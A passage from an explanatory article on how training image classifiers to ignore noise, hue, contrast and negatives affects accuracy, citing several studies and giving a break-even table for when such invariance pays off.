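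Their explanation treats a picture as a sum of waves. Slow waves carry the broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves carry fine detail. Noise is spread evenly over all speeds, so compared with a natural picture it has far more fast waves. A contrast change is different, as its formula shows. The amount it adds to each pixel is

x′ − x = (f − 1)·(x − m),

which is a scaled copy of the picture itself, and natural pictures consist mostly of slow waves. A network trained on noise learns to distrust fine detail and to rely on the broad areas, which are the part that fog and contrast changes alter most.

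Yin and colleagues tested this by adding noise made only of the lowest spatial frequencies. The ordinarily trained network made less than half as many errors as the other two. Filtering out high frequencies before the first layer also improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it in fog and at low contrast. But one result went against the explanation. Training a network on noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog reduced its accuracy in the densest fog from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog also fades the image underneath, which added noise doesn't do, so matching the frequencies was probably not enough.

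This trade-off isn't inevitable. AutoAugment, a mixture of image operations that an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean images, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions in the CIFAR-10 version of ImageNet-C. Training on varied changes seems to keep the network from shifting its reliance to a single remaining clue.

Adversarial training can also make a network more sensitive to hue. In the comparison by Kihara and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-34 was 11.2 points less accurate than an ordinary one under hue shifts. It was already 7.9 points less accurate on normal pictures, so the extra sensitivity to hue accounts for the remaining 3.3 points. The event-camera student withstood JPEG compression well but was more sensitive than the ordinary network to strong contrast changes, which weaken the edges it relies on.

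Photographic negatives are an older example. *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images* (2017) found much lower accuracy on negatives than on pictures like those in training. According to Le and Kayal, the same work showed that networks can do better on negatives, but do worse on normal pictures as a result. Part of that drop comes from lost information. A polar bear looks dark in a negative, so a network that gives a picture and its negative the same label can't use the lightness of the fur to separate polar bears from black bears.

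### Changes that cost almost nothing

In several experiments, training for invariance reduced accuracy on normal pictures slightly or not at all. On CIFAR-10, the VGG that Le and Kayal trained on shifted colours classified 82.3% of normal pictures correctly, against 82.8% for the ordinary VGG. That gap is little more than the variation between training runs, and the first network was 19.1 points better on shifted pictures. Mertens and colleagues found that accuracy on normal pictures stayed within about half a point after retraining on random hues, and Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner reported no side effects from random contrast. In tests by Kihara and colleagues, noise training raised accuracy by half a point on normal pictures and by 0.8 points under hue shifts.

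These results don't contradict the others. CIFAR-10's ten classes include no pair like lemons and limes, so there is little colour information to lose. Mertens and colleagues mostly used hue shifts under 60 degrees and tested the average over all 1,000 classes, which can hide losses in a few of them, as Kirichenko and colleagues' result with colour jitter illustrates. Lowering contrast rarely makes one kind of object look like another. Invariance lowered accuracy when the method removed a clue that the labels needed, and the cases without a loss were mostly those in which the change was irrelevant to the labels.

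### Which changes to ignore

Training should therefore make a classifier ignore a change only at strengths that occur in the pictures it will receive and that never turn one of its classes into another.

Moderate changes in brightness and contrast, and realistic changes in the colour of the light, pass this test for almost any list of classes. Hue shifts pass for cars, but for fruit they pass only if they stay below half the hue distance between the closest pair of classes. Saturation changes are safe for most objects but risky for a robot that has to tell red objects from pink ones. The classes to check are the colour-diagnostic ones, which people also recognise more slowly in the wrong colour. If the classes are not yet known, as with a general-purpose encoder, it is safer to keep colour in the features, for instance with separate branches, and let the final classifier discard it.

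The rule removes the worst choices, but a change that passes can still cost some accuracy. The break-even share then helps to compare methods.

| Method and altered pictures | Points lost on ordinary pictures | Points gained on altered ones | Pays if altered share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event-camera teacher, greyscale | 4.2 | 2.2 | 66% |
| Robot with every property varied, disruptive light | 30.0 | 16.2 | 65% |
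| Event-camera teacher, hue shifts | 4.2 | 3.6 | 54% |
| Edge-map teacher, hue shifts | 2.8 | 4.3 | 39% |
| Edge units in the first layer, negatives | 5.3 | 43.6 | 11% |
| Random colour shifts in training, shifted colours | 0.5 | 19.1 | 3% |

The figures come from different networks and tests, so small differences between rows mean little. A method with a low share isn't necessarily the best one available. The robot's 65% doesn't matter, because keeping hue fixed did better in both kinds of light.

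The averages in the table can hide harm to individual classes. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training a second network with milder augmentation and comparing the two class by class, counting both the images of each class that are misclassified and the images of other classes that are wrongly assigned to it. For colour, the test set also needs some pairs that can be told apart only by colour, like the red and blue balls that revealed the robot's colour-blindness.
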